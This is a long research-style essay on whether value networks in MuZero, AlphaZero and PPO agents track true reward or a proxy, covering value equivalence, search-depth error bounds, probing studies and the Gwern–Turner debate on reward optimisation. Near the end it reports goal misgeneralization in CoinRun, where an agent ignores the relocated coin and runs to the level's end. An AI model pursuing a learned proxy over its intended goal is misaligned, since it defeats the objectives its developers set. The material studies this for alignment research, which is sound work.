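A year later, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, relaxed the requirement. *Order-k* value equivalence asks for agreement only after k applications of the operator:

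T̃_π^k v = T_π^k v

An order-5 model can be wrong about what happens after one step, as long as the five-step totals are right. As k increases, the initial guess v matters less, because its weight is γ^k. In the limit, v drops out, and the only remaining requirement is that each policy in the set has the same value in the model as in the environment, which is called *proper* value equivalence.

Even if the set contains every possible policy, many different models can pass this test. For example, if the background of an image has no effect on values, the background in the model can behave in any way. Grimm and colleagues produced a properly value-equivalent model of a grid with four rooms. Paths in the model included many diagonal moves that the real grid doesn't allow, but every policy had the right value because the errors balanced out.

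In the corridor, this means MuZero's hidden state could be a single number, the distance to the right-hand end. The prize never moves in training, so that number is enough to predict every reward and value, and encoding the prize's position separately would not reduce the prediction errors. If the representation function leaves the prize's position out of the hidden state, the value network can't respond to it.

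If a model is properly value equivalent for every *deterministic* policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state), meaning it gives each one the right value, then the best policy in the model is guaranteed to be the best in the environment. The guarantee can fail if even one deterministic policy is left out, since that policy might be the best and the model might give it too low a value.

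MuZero's loss covers far fewer policies than that. Grimm and colleagues proved that the loss, multiplied by a constant, is an upper bound on the squared error in proper value equivalence for a single policy, the one MuZero is currently following. The proof replaces the cross-entropy loss with squared error, treats the search's value as equal to v̂, and assumes that errors in the value estimates are reasonably smooth. They acknowledge that it leaves out many details of the program.

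A model that is properly value equivalent for only one policy can mislead a search. Even the corridor has 64 deterministic policies, one for each combination of left and right in the first six cells. Suppose MuZero always goes right, and its model wrongly predicts that a step left would put it on the prize. The model is still properly value equivalent for "always go right", because that policy never steps left, but a search that used the model would step left immediately.

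In practice, MuZero would probably discover this mistake, because it samples its actions and would sometimes step left. Its stored games also come from a series of past policies. Grimm and colleagues tried widening the set on purpose by storing past policies along with their value functions and adding a loss term for them. In a version of MuZero that had no stored games, this produced a small improvement in the median score across the 57 Atari games. But a search can still consider sequences of actions that no version of the program has played, and the guarantee doesn't extend to those. (He and colleagues have measured how MuZero's learned models do on unfamiliar policies.)

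### An error that more data would not fix

The value network can miss the true return even without gaps in coverage. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, asked whether losses like MuZero's lead to the correct values even with ideal data. They call a loss *calibrated* if minimising it never selects a wrong model or value function when a correct one is available.

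The answer depends on whether the learned model is deterministic or random. Suppose a coin flip leads either to a state worth 0 or to a state worth 100. During training, a random model samples its own coin flip independently of the real one, so half the time it generates one state while the target comes from the other. The target for each state therefore averages 50, and the loss is lowest when the network assigns 50 to both.

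This happens even if the model's coin is a perfect copy of the real one. Voelcker and colleagues prove that losses of this kind favour value functions that vary too little from state to state. They recommend correcting the model's loss for the variance and training the value network separately, on states that actually occurred. (MuZero's own loss includes one such comparison, at k = 0 before the model takes any step, which should soften the effect.)

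The original MuZero has a deterministic model, which Voelcker and colleagues classify as calibrated even when the environment is random. Such a model can represent the result of the coin flip as a single hidden state worth 50, the correct average, though no real state is worth 50. *λ-models* (Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2023) had made a broader criticism, describing MuZero's value loss as biased in random environments generally. The 2025 analysis confines the problem to random models. A planner with a random model could simulate its environment perfectly and have unlimited experience, and its value network could still learn something other than the expected return.

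## Does deeper search make the value network's errors disappear?

Looking further ahead makes the value network's errors matter less, and with an exact model and unlimited search they would disappear. But in Atari, MuZero doesn't look far enough ahead for this to help much. It also searches a learned model, so a deeper search relies less on the value network but more on the model's other predictions.

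### The dispute over AlphaZero

The claim that search removes the errors comes from Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, who argued about it with Turner in the comments on Turner's *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). Gwern accused Turner of treating AlphaZero as an exception people could safely ignore, even though one would expect a very capable AI to plan and search.

Turner replied that AlphaZero isn't an exception. Its training fits a leaf evaluator to a reward signal, then improves the evaluator using a search that relies on it. Turner thinks this doesn't imply that the whole system optimises reward or cares about it. The system might be pursuing something that previously correlated with reward, such as capturing pieces. He would concede the point if most of the system's "optimization power" came from a tree search on reward itself.

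Gwern's answer, also in the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, was that tree search converges. If AlphaZero keeps expanding its tree, every line eventually reaches the end of a game, where the simulator provides the true result. Mistakes in the network's earlier estimates then wash out. A search that has learned this way that a capture loses the game won't make the capture, however highly the network rates it. For Gwern, the network is only "a cache or an amortization of the search algorithm", and adding a cache to a function doesn't change what the function computes. Gwern added that training corrects the network too, since its estimates derive from real results in the first place. (As an illustration, Gwern mentioned that tree-search programs give up pieces or territory when they are ahead, to secure the win rather than a large margin.)

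Turner and Gwern both accept that a search that reaches real rewards optimises reward, but they disagree about whether AlphaZero does such a search. Gwern is describing what AlphaZero would do with unlimited search, while Turner is describing what it does with the search it has. In another discussion, about networks trained to play Othello, Turner had accepted that tree search and full backward induction optimise reward. That discussion seems to have prompted the September 2023 note that limits *Reward is not the optimization target* to model-free methods. When Gwern quoted Turner's remark about tree search, Turner explained that he had meant searches that use actual reward at the leaves.

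A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 900 sequences of two moves, which is more than AlphaZero's 800 simulations. AlphaZero looks much further ahead than two moves only because it ignores most of the alternatives, and the network's outputs determine which ones it ignores.

The comparison with a cache also seems too favorable to the value network. A cache stores answers that a program has already computed, and when an answer is missing, the program computes it. The value network gives a number for every position, including positions unlike any it was trained on, with no sign that an answer is missing.

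Turner's own test is also hard to apply. Elsewhere in the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he says he would call a model-based agent "reward-driven" if it is effective and most of its optimisation comes from direct search rather than from evaluating leaves. He thinks AlphaZero fails this test, partly because it was still extremely good without tree search. But AlphaZero without search is a network that learned from the results of many earlier searches, so it's unclear how much of its skill to credit to search, and Turner doesn't say how to decide.

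### What an exact model would guarantee

Gwern's argument can be made precise for games with a discount factor γ below 1 by asking how much return a planner can lose compared with perfect play. Suppose the planner knows the environment exactly and scores every sequence of h actions by its real rewards plus γ^h times the value estimate at the end. Suppose also that the value estimate is always within ε of the best achievable return.

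If the planner looks one step ahead, it scores each action by r + γv. The reward r is exact, so the score is off by at most γε. The planner might underrate the best action by that much and overrate another action by the same amount, so its choice can be worse than the best one by up to 2γε. It could make a mistake of this size at every step, which limits the total loss to

2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γε/(1 − γ)

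Now suppose it looks further ahead. Taking the best one-step score in each state gives a new value estimate for that state, and the new estimate is off by at most γε, because γ multiplies the only inexact part. Each additional step of lookahead multiplies the error by γ again. A planner that looks h steps ahead therefore chooses as if it looked one step ahead using a value estimate that had already been improved h − 1 times. Replacing ε with γ^(h−1)ε gives

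loss ≤ 2γ^h ε/(1 − γ)

This limit falls to zero as h grows, without any change to the value network. With MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997, however, it falls very slowly:

| Steps ahead, h | Playing time covered | Largest possible loss | Value error at which the limit reaches 333 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 seconds | 665ε | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.33 seconds | 657ε | 0.51 |
| 231 | 15 seconds | 333ε | 1.0 |
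| 1,000 | 67 seconds | 33ε | 10 |

The last column is for the game that pays one point at every step forever, where the whole return is about 333 points. With five steps of lookahead, the guarantee is useful for this game only if the value network is always accurate to within about half a point, or 0.15% of the return. With 1,000 steps, accuracy to within 3% of the return would be enough to bring the limit below the whole return.

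The guarantee also requires the planner to consider every sequence. With all 18 Atari actions, there are about 1.9 million sequences of five actions, but MuZero runs only 50 simulations. The number of sequences of 1,000 actions has more than 1,250 digits.

The actual loss can be much smaller than the limit. If the value network overrated every state by the same 10 points, all the scores would rise equally and the planner would lose nothing. Some correct forecasts also count as errors, because ε measures the distance from the best achievable return, while training fits v̂ to the return from MuZero's own play. Search can help with this kind of error too, by finding better play than the network was trained on.

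However, the formula doesn't guarantee that each extra step will improve the choice. Suppose the value network is right about every state one step away but badly overrates a state two steps away. A planner that looks one step ahead chooses correctly, but one that looks two steps ahead can choose the wrong action because it leads to the overrated state.

In chess and Go, γ is 1, so the formula divides by zero and gives no limit. An error in the value of a leaf 20 moves away counts as much as an error one move away. Deeper search is guaranteed to remove the errors of AlphaZero's value network only if every line reaches the end of the game, where true results replace the network's estimates. Until then, the errors are not guaranteed to shrink with depth.

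### What MuZero's search converges on

Schrittwieser and colleagues say that Monte Carlo tree search, on which their search is based, converges asymptotically to the optimal policy in single-player settings and to the value of perfect play in two-player games. The pUCT rule suggests why. The exploration bonus for a neglected action keeps growing, so the search eventually returns to every action that the policy prior gives nonzero probability. As the tree deepens, the crude estimates from early leaves make up less of each action's average value.

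But the search converges on the best policy for whatever it searches, which is the game itself in AlphaZero and the learned model in MuZero.

In Atari, searching the learned model to unlimited depth would remove v̂ from the score, because its discount, γ^d, goes to zero. The score would then consist of predicted rewards, r̂, along a series of hidden states that the network also predicted. This would bring the planner closer to real reward only if the reward head had learned to predict that reward correctly.

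The robot in the corridor illustrates both possibilities. Its value network, E, learned to estimate the distance to the right-hand end, and someone has moved the prize from cell 7 to cell 1. Starting from cell 4, the robot goes right if it searches one or two steps ahead. In the two-step search, two steps to the right score 0.81 and two steps to the left score 0.53. If its model predicts movement correctly and its reward head has learned to predict reward for touching the prize, a three-step search finds the prize. Going left three times scores at least 0.81, while the best line that starts to the right scores 0.66, so the robot goes left even though its value network is as wrong as before.

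Here Gwern's argument works. But the reward head might instead have learned that reaching the right-hand end gives reward, which would have fit the training data equally well. The search would then predict a reward for reaching cell 7, and the robot would go right no matter how deep the search was.

In board games, even an unlimited search would not remove v̂, because every score in MuZero's tree comes from the value network, including scores past the end of the game. A deeper search would put more of the leaves at or beyond the end of the game, where v̂ is easier to get right because it only has to reflect who has won, but MuZero would still depend on the network for that result. So the version of Gwern's argument in which true results replace the network's estimates applies to AlphaZero but not to MuZero playing the same game.

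A learned model can also make deeper search less accurate. Suppose every predicted reward is off by at most η and the value at the leaf is off by at most ε. The score of a line of h steps can then be off by as much as

η(1 − γ^h)/(1 − γ) + γ^h ε

The first term grows with depth and the second shrinks. Searching deeper lowers the total only if ε is larger than η/(1 − γ), which is about 333 times η when γ is 0.997. With a reward error of 0.01 points per step, the worst possible error in the score is:

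| Steps ahead, h | If the value error is 1 point | If the value error is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.03 | 9.90 |
| 100 | 1.61 | 8.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.22 | 3.66 |

By this measure, a planner with a good value network would do better to stop early. The calculation also understates the model's errors, because it assumes that predictions far into the future are as accurate as predictions of the next step.

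Some newer planners look further ahead by taking longer steps instead of more of them. *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (Wang, Wang and Pajarinen, 2026) describes a MuZero-style search for problems such as planning routes over several days. Each step in its search tree is a subgoal, and the model predicts the total reward collected while pursuing that subgoal and the hidden state that follows. If each subgoal took 20 ordinary steps, five subgoals would cover 100 steps. At MuZero's Atari discount, the leaf value's share of a steady return would then be 74%, compared with 98.5% after five ordinary steps.

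The search still ends with a learned value, though, and the predicted rewards now depend on more than the environment. They are predictions of the reward a separate low-level controller will collect while pursuing the subgoal, with a budget that another learned policy chooses. Wang and colleagues also discount once per subgoal, however long it takes, which they describe as an approximation that simplifies the search. So even if every prediction is right, the planning objective is not quite the ordinary discounted return.

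### Giving trained programs more time to search

If search corrects the network's errors, a trained program should play better when it has more time to search. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested this with trained versions of MuZero and found very different results in Go and Atari.

"Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model" compares MuZero with AlphaZero in Go at different thinking times. Both programs trained with 800 simulations per move, which takes about 0.1 seconds. MuZero kept improving with searches of up to 10 seconds, about a hundred times longer than in training, and it matched AlphaZero, which searched with the exact rules. So in Go the learned model remained good enough for much longer searches than it was trained for. We would also expect this improvement if search corrects some of the value network's errors. But both programs still scored leaves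 with a value network, so the experiment doesn't show how much error was left.

In the same kind of test across the 57 Atari games, longer searches improved MuZero's average score only slightly. MuZero had trained with 50 simulations per move, and its score levelled off at around 100 simulations. With much longer searches, the score stayed about the same or fell slightly. MuZero played well even with a single simulation, when the policy prior alone chooses the action.

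Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model is less accurate in Atari than in Go, and that by the end of training the policy prior has already learned most of what search can add. The arithmetic above is another reason not to expect much from deeper search. Even if 100 simulations all extended a single line, the leaf value would still account for 74% of a steady return.

Hamrick and colleagues ran a similar test on seven tasks: two Atari games, three simulated control tasks, Sokoban and Minipacman, a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man. MuZero scored 7.4 percentage points higher with its usual search budget than with no search. With up to 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points lower than at the usual budget. Sokoban and a control task called Acrobot improved slightly with more search, Minipacman got worse, and the rest showed no overall effect.

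They then replaced the learned model with the real simulator, which removes one of the two possible sources of error. This is close to the situation Gwern describes, with an exact model and a growing search. Most tasks improved as the number of simulations rose, but the median gain across all tasks was only about 2 percentage points over the usual number of simulations. The exception was Ms. Pac-Man, where the score more than doubled at 625 simulations. But the simulator gave the search an unfair advantage there, because it contained hidden information such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

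Errors in the networks showed up on unfamiliar mazes even when the search used the exact simulator. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes, using 10 simulations per move, and tested them on new mazes. With the learned model, scores rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. With the simulator, scores were somewhat better, especially for agents that had seen few mazes. But they levelled off far below what an agent could reach by training directly on the new mazes, and they began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

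Hamrick and colleagues attribute that fall to errors in the value network and the policy prior, since the simulator is exact. The result shows that a search with an exact model can be several hundred times larger than in training and still be getting worse rather than converging. It doesn't refute Gwern's argument, because 3,125 simulations are very far from a complete search.

### How much of MuZero's skill comes from search?

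Turner's test depends on where the optimisation comes from. Hamrick and colleagues came closest to measuring this by removing search from different parts of MuZero. They used the same seven tasks plus Go on a 9×9 board, trained each version ten times per task, and scaled the scores so that random play was 0% and the full program was 100%.

| Depth of search for training targets | Moves during training | Moves when tested | Median score |
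|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Policy prior | Policy prior | 46.7% |
| Full | Policy prior | Policy prior | 68.5% |
| One step | Full search | Policy prior | 66.7% |
| Full | Full search | Policy prior | 90.3% |
| Full | Full search | Full search | 100% |

Search helps mostly during training, when it gives the policy prior better choices to imitate and leads the program into more useful situations to learn from. After training, MuZero can stop searching and still keep 90.3% of its performance at the median. In Acrobot and Go, however, searching during play made a large difference.

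This supports Turner's remark that AlphaZero was still very good without its tree search. It doesn't settle the dispute, because the version that plays without search doesn't use the value network to choose moves either. The comparison separates search from the policy prior, while Turner distinguishes real reward from the leaf evaluator. It also leaves out what the policy prior learned from search, since the score was only about half as high without any deep search in training.

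Search depth during training matters more directly for the value network. Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree to one, two, three or five steps, or left it unlimited, while keeping the number of simulations fixed. They measured how well the resulting policy prior played on its own. In most tasks, depth made little difference. Even in Sokoban and Go, a two-step tree was enough for reasonable performance, though deeper trees helped.

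In a two-step search, the value network estimates the value of everything that happens after the second action. If errors in v̂ usually ruined such a search, deeper trees should do much better. But a MuZero trained with shallow trees can play nearly as well, so the value networks in these tasks seem to have been good enough to need little correction from deep search, at least in familiar situations. For the same reason, MuZero's success is not evidence that deep search has replaced the value network with predicted rewards.

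Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero learned to play Ms. Pac-Man effectively with only 6 simulations per move, too few to try each of the game's 8 actions once. More simulations during training still improved its scores considerably.

### Testing the learned model without the value network

He et al. looked at the other half of the problem, whether the learned model is accurate enough for search to find better policies. They trained 30 MuZero agents on a pole-balancing task, 30 on Lunar Lander (a spacecraft-landing game) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. None of the tasks involved randomness, which should have made them easy to model.

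They first gave the model a starting state and a sequence of actions, then compared the sum of its predicted rewards with the sum from the real environment. This test did not use the value network. The predicted sums were very accurate for one or a few steps, but the errors grew steadily as the sequences became longer, even though none was longer than those used in training (10 steps for the first two tasks and 5 for Breakout). The errors grew even when the actions were chosen by MuZero's own policy, which had produced the training data.

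The model's predictions were less accurate for action sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. Jinke He and colleagues found this by ranking every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole-balancing task, and every sequence of four in the other two tasks, by how likely MuZero was to choose it. The pattern held in all three tasks and at different stages of training.

A planner needs accurate predictions for exactly those unfamiliar sequences, because it can only improve on its current behaviour by doing something different. He and colleagues demonstrated this by asking models from early in training to evaluate the policies that the same agents would learn later. In pole-balancing and Lunar Lander, the errors were large. An early model doesn't predict correctly how good the later policy is, so searching that model more deeply won't necessarily find it. (The effect was weaker in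 Breakout, where sequences of five steps may have been too short to show a difference.)

Finally, to test search itself, they replaced the value network's estimates at the leaves with random play inside the model, for up to 16 steps in pole-balancing, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout. They ran the search once with MuZero's policy prior and once with a prior that gave every action the same probability.

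Without the trained prior, searching the learned model had some success in pole-balancing, though much less than the same search with a perfect simulator. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the trained prior, searching the learned model did better than the prior alone in pole-balancing and Lunar Lander, though the gain was modest compared with searching the simulator. In Breakout it never did better than the prior.

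The comparison with the simulator supports part of Gwern's argument. When the search used the exact simulator, the trained prior's advantage mostly shrank as the number of simulations rose, which is what we would expect if the network only makes the search faster. With the learned model, the advantage did not shrink quickly. The search still needed the prior to keep it near actions that the model predicts well.

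Since He and colleagues removed the value network from these searches, the failures come from the model and don't show how large the errors in v̂ are. If anything, they may suggest v̂ is useful. In Breakout, the complete MuZero, with its value network at the leaves, played substantially better than its policy prior, but the version with random play at the leaves did not. Random play estimates a state's value poorly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value network's contribution, but it's consistent with the value network providing most of the benefit of search in that game.

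He et al. speculate that MuZero's model may not be very useful for finding new plans. They suggest that it mainly gives the network a richer way to represent values and policies, as if the search added more layers to the network. If so, searching deeper in MuZero is more like running a larger heuristic than looking up the game's future rewards.

### Correction by further training

Gwern also argued that training corrects the errors that search leaves behind. Unlike correction by search, this depends on real rewards. If the value network overrates a state, the search steers the program toward it, the program receives the actual rewards there, and the next updates lower the estimate. In another comment, Gwern pointed out that overestimates can be useful because they encourage exploration.

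Underestimates are harder to correct because the search tends to avoid the states it underrates, so the program collects less data that would raise their values. MuZero samples its moves during training partly to explore such states, but this covers only those it can reach by small deviations from its usual play.

In the discussion about Othello, Turner also doubted that convergence theorems are very informative about realistic systems, since developers usually stop training long before convergence. Gwern agreed that most agents would not converge fully outside simple problems like Othello. Turner also suspected that Gwern was using the word "agent" for both the learning process and the trained network it produces. The distinction matters for MuZero because the learning process receives real rewards and can correct its estimates, while a trained network with frozen weights can only search.

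Falling short of convergence is not necessarily reassuring. A critical review in the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* accepts that deep learning often settles on something other than the policy that earns the most reward, but argues that if an AI would be dangerous under ideal training, errors in the training are unlikely to make it safe. Counting on them would be like hoping that a rocket will reach the moon because of the errors in its equations. This argument about safety doesn't show that a planner aims at reward, because a planner can be dangerous without doing so.

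In the corridor, after the prize moved to cell 1, the robot with a correct reward head and a one-step search got stuck between cells 5 and 6. If its weights are frozen, it stays stuck. Suppose instead that it keeps training on targets that combine ten observed rewards with a later search value, and that it can adjust its estimate for each cell separately.

The ten rewards are all zero, and the later value is multiplied by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The targets for cells 5 and 6 are therefore about 0.31 and 0.28, far below the old estimates of 0.9 and 1. Once the value network learns these targets, cell 4 looks better than cell 6, so the robot moves left. It gets stuck again between cells 3 and 4 until their estimates fall too. Then it reaches cell 2, where the reward head predicts a reward for the next step left, and the robot takes the prize.

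## What have the value networks of trained agents been found to track?

In chess and Go, trained value networks seem to track the chance of winning fairly well, and in chess, features such as material and king safety predict their output. In the platform game CoinRun, a value network learned to rate the end of the level highly whether or not the coin that gives the reward was there. This difference probably comes from the training data. Chess and Go players often lose despite showing the usual signs of winning, whereas CoinRun's training levels always had the coin at the end.

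### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero's network for human chess concepts. They counted as a concept any function that computes a number from a position, such as 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many of these came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose hand-written evaluation adds up scores for features such as material, king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They wrote another 116 themselves, for details such as forks, pins and pawn structure.

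McGrath and colleagues looked for these concepts with *probes*. Each of the network's 20 main layers turns the position into 16,384 numbers, and a probe is a small separate model trained to compute the concept from them. For a concept like mobility, the probe was a weighted sum of these numbers, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. This kept the probe from doing much chess calculation of its own. They trained probes for every layer at many points over a million training steps, then tested them on unseen positions from human games.

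Early in training, probes could predict almost none of the variation in Stockfish's total score, and their accuracy began to rise substantially only after 16,000 steps. From 64,000 steps onward, a probe on the tenth layer explained more than 75% of the variation.

The network also seems to look ahead a little by itself. Probes could predict whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and were more accurate in later layers. The probes' errors are also consistent with this. In the 12 positions where a probe most overrated White compared with Stockfish's score, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because its search follows an exchange of pieces to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, and the value network then has to evaluate the position.

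A probe can show that a layer contains information, but not that the value estimate v̂ depends on it. McGrath and colleagues say that their method measures correlation and can't distinguish a concept from something else that usually accompanies it. For threats and material imbalance, the probes' accuracy peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply, so the network may use this information and then discard it before computing its outputs.

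The natural next step would be to change one concept and see whether v̂ changes. This is hard in chess because the concepts are entangled. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

### Which concepts predict the value output?

McGrath and colleagues also worked backward from the output, by fitting a formula that predicts v̂ from the concepts:

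v̂ ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the values of the concepts in a position, the w's are weights, and b is a constant. The function tanh maps the sum to a value between −1 and 1, as the value network's last step does. They fitted the weights separately at each stage of training, using 100,000 positions.

When the formula contained only differences in piece counts, the weights settled near the textbook values (roughly 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen) by about 128,000 steps. A second version used six of Stockfish's broader concepts, scaled so that their weights were comparable. Material began to predict v̂ at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, mobility and threats followed from 32,000 steps. Space (control of territory on the board) came late and had a low weight, and imbalance contributed almost nothing.

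Material would get a large weight even if the value network forecast the result perfectly, because the side with more material usually wins. These weights therefore don't show that the network merely counts pieces. A network that did would give different values from a perfect forecaster in positions where the side with less material is winning.

The games that AlphaZero played against earlier versions of itself contain such positions. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and one of the paper's authors, studied samples of 100 games from each pairing before he saw the other results. He thought the program evaluated material crudely after 16,000 training steps and soundly after 32,000. The 64,000-step version gave up material for long-term attacks, and its less-trained opponent sometimes underestimated their strength. The 128,000-step version predicted much more accurately which attacks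 would succeed, so it sometimes accepted the sacrificed material, defended and won.

So AlphaZero learned the value of material first and later learned when material is misleading. This suggests v̂ moved away from a simple proxy as training continued. But Kramnik was judging the whole program, and its search could account for some of the sacrifices.

Human concepts may also not cover everything the network uses. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for chess concepts in AlphaZero that did not start from human labels. The search kept only concepts that another AI agent could learn and that were new compared with human games. Four leading grandmasters then studied puzzles based on these concepts. A value network could depend on such features without probes for human concepts detecting them.

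In a small enough game, researchers can instead compare v̂ with the result of perfect play. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports such a comparison for AlphaZero across all the legal positions of a game. A noticeable group of positions had squared errors above 1, where AlphaZero predicted a loss in a won position or the reverse. Another group had squared errors above 3.5. If values run from −1 to 1, a squared error above 3.5 means that v̂ was below −0.87 in a won position or above 0.87 in a lost one.

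AlphaZero's value network was confidently wrong in some positions of this game, but AlphaZero still played optimally when it used search. The comparison reveals errors that a probe would miss, though it doesn't show which features caused them.

### What do MuZero's hidden states contain?

MuZero's value network can track only what its hidden states contain, so researchers have looked inside those too.

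de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, trained MuZero on MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The real situation consists of two numbers, the car's position and its velocity. They gave MuZero a hidden state of only four numbers so that they could plot most of its variation in three dimensions.

The plots show that MuZero had largely recovered the car's real position and velocity, though it was never trained to reproduce them. It had also distorted the space, putting low-value states on one side and high-value states on the other. Some states with almost the same position and velocity have very different values, and these ended up far apart. Value might not be the reason, however, because in MountainCar the car can also move quickly between states with similar values. The plots can't show whether the hidden states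 are organised by value or by how quickly the car can get from one state to another.

de Vries and colleagues then followed the same sequence of actions in two ways. They computed the hidden states from the real observations at each step, and they also let the learned model imagine every step after the first. The two paths should have coincided, but they often ran through completely different regions. The same situation can therefore reach the value network as two different inputs, depending on whether the car is really there or MuZero is imagining it. The original loss doesn't penalise this mismatch.

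MuZero agents could still plan despite the mismatch. They could solve MountainCar when they observed the real state only once every 10 steps and otherwise relied on the model. One version, trained with an extra penalty on the mismatch, solved it with one observation every 200 steps, though this result comes from a single run.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) studied larger games by training a decoder, an extra network that turns hidden states back into boards or screens. The games were 9×9 Go, Gomoku (won by getting five stones in a row) and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. The decoded boards were mostly accurate in familiar positions but became blurry when the model predicted many steps ahead. The decoded Atari screens were worse. The ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man were blurry, and the ball in Breakout could be missing even before the model had predicted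 any steps.

MuZero's hidden states may encode the ball's position even though the decoded pictures don't show it, because the quality of the pictures depended heavily on how much weight the decoder had in training. The clear Go boards, on the other hand, may overstate how much of the board an ordinary MuZero's hidden states contain. Training in that experiment rewarded hidden states from which the decoder could reconstruct the board, and ordinary MuZero training does not. Hamrick and colleagues found that adding a similar loss left MuZero's performance about the same but made its model more faithful.

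One search tree that Guei and colleagues decoded comes close to testing whether v̂ tracks who won or just rows of five. In a Gomoku position, Black won by completing five in a row, but the search continued past the end of the game, and White then completed five in a row as well. If v̂ had responded only to rows of five, White's row should have changed it, but v̂ still strongly favored Black.

The same held over 500 games. When Guei and colleagues ran the model past the end of each game, v̂ stayed close to the true result for about 10 further steps. MuZero is trained to do this, but the result shows that the hidden states carry information about who has already won, which one could not always tell from the current pattern of stones.

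Guei and colleagues also measured how much imagining future states adds to the error in v̂. In Go, averaging the values along an imagined line reduced the error considerably, because some values were too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancelled. In Pong, averaging made no significant difference, because the errors tended to go in the same direction.

This measurement compares v̂ for imagined states with v̂ for the corresponding real states, not with the true return. If the value network tracks a proxy, both estimates will track it, and the measured error can be zero. The robot in the corridor had this problem. Averaging wouldn't have helped, because its value network was wrong in the same direction throughout the right-hand side.

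### Winning or winning by more

The contrast between reward and proxy is clearer in Go. A player wins by having more points at the end, so a big lead in territory is a strong sign of winning. But AlphaGo and its successors received the same reward for winning by half a point as for winning by fifty.

With a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected return is simply the probability of winning. Suppose a program is ahead and has to choose between a safe move and a greedy one. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the final margin is the same size whether it wins or loses:

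| Move | Chance of winning | Final margin | Score with a 0/1 reward | Score if the reward is the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99% | 2 points | 0.99 | 1.96 |
| Greedy | 90% | 20 points | 0.90 | 16 |

A program that maximises the chance of winning plays the safe move and gives up 18 points of margin. When it is behind, it should gamble, because losing by 40 points is no worse than losing by 2. When several moves are certain to win, they score the same, so its objective doesn't favour the one that wins by the most.

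*Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) points out that AlphaGo and programs derived from it play endgame moves that a player trying to win by as much as possible would regard as mistakes. These moves are evidence against the programs pursuing territory or captured stones for their own sake, one possibility Turner raised about AlphaZero.

To test a different reward, Pasqualini and colleagues changed Leela Zero, an open-source version of AlphaGo Zero, so that it predicted the final score difference on a 9×9 board. The search then ranked moves by expected score instead of the chance of winning. They trained the program on about 1.4 million games it played against itself.

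The resulting program was much weaker than SAI, a similar program trained on wins and losses. After a comparable number of games, it was rated about 1,500 Elo points lower, a gap at which the weaker player would be expected to win less than one game in 5,000. It also lost 14 of 15 games to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, although it had a clear advantage in several of them.

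Its style of play matched its reward. In balanced positions, it often tried to increase its lead instead of settling for a narrow win, and lost as a result. It also seemed unable to sacrifice a few stones for a better final result. Pasqualini and colleagues suggest that training on score may have directly caused the overreaching. Weak play may also explain some of it, since a program that misjudges positions will also overreach. Training didn't depend only on score either, because a new network replaced the old one only if it won at least 55% of their games.

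Although the score-trained Go program was weaker, rewarding the margin does not always weaken a program. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) compares two tree-search programs in Carcassonne, a board game in which players score points by placing tiles. The program that used the score difference as its reward beat the one that used wins and losses 48 games to 2 when it moved second and 45 to 4 when it moved first. Perhaps the score gave a short search more information.

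The difference in style is the more useful evidence here because it suggests that a Go program's choices follow the quantity its value network learned to predict, even though moves that increase the margin usually also make a win more likely. But Go is a favourable case, because the millions of positions used to train a network on wins include large leads that collapse and narrow leads that hold. If the network relied too heavily on territory, its forecasts would be wrong in those games and training would correct them.

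### Moving the coin in CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a case where training provides no such correction. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin gives the only reward, which is 10, and ends the episode. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The levels varied in every other way, so the agent couldn't memorise a route.

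Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the training reward.

An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same problem, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. It suggests that the standard agent may simply have been better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. A success rate near 60% is therefore weak evidence that an agent is pursuing the coin.

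The agent learned with PPO, which trains a policy, called the *actor*, and a value network, called the *critic*. Langosco and colleagues tested the critic separately on 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

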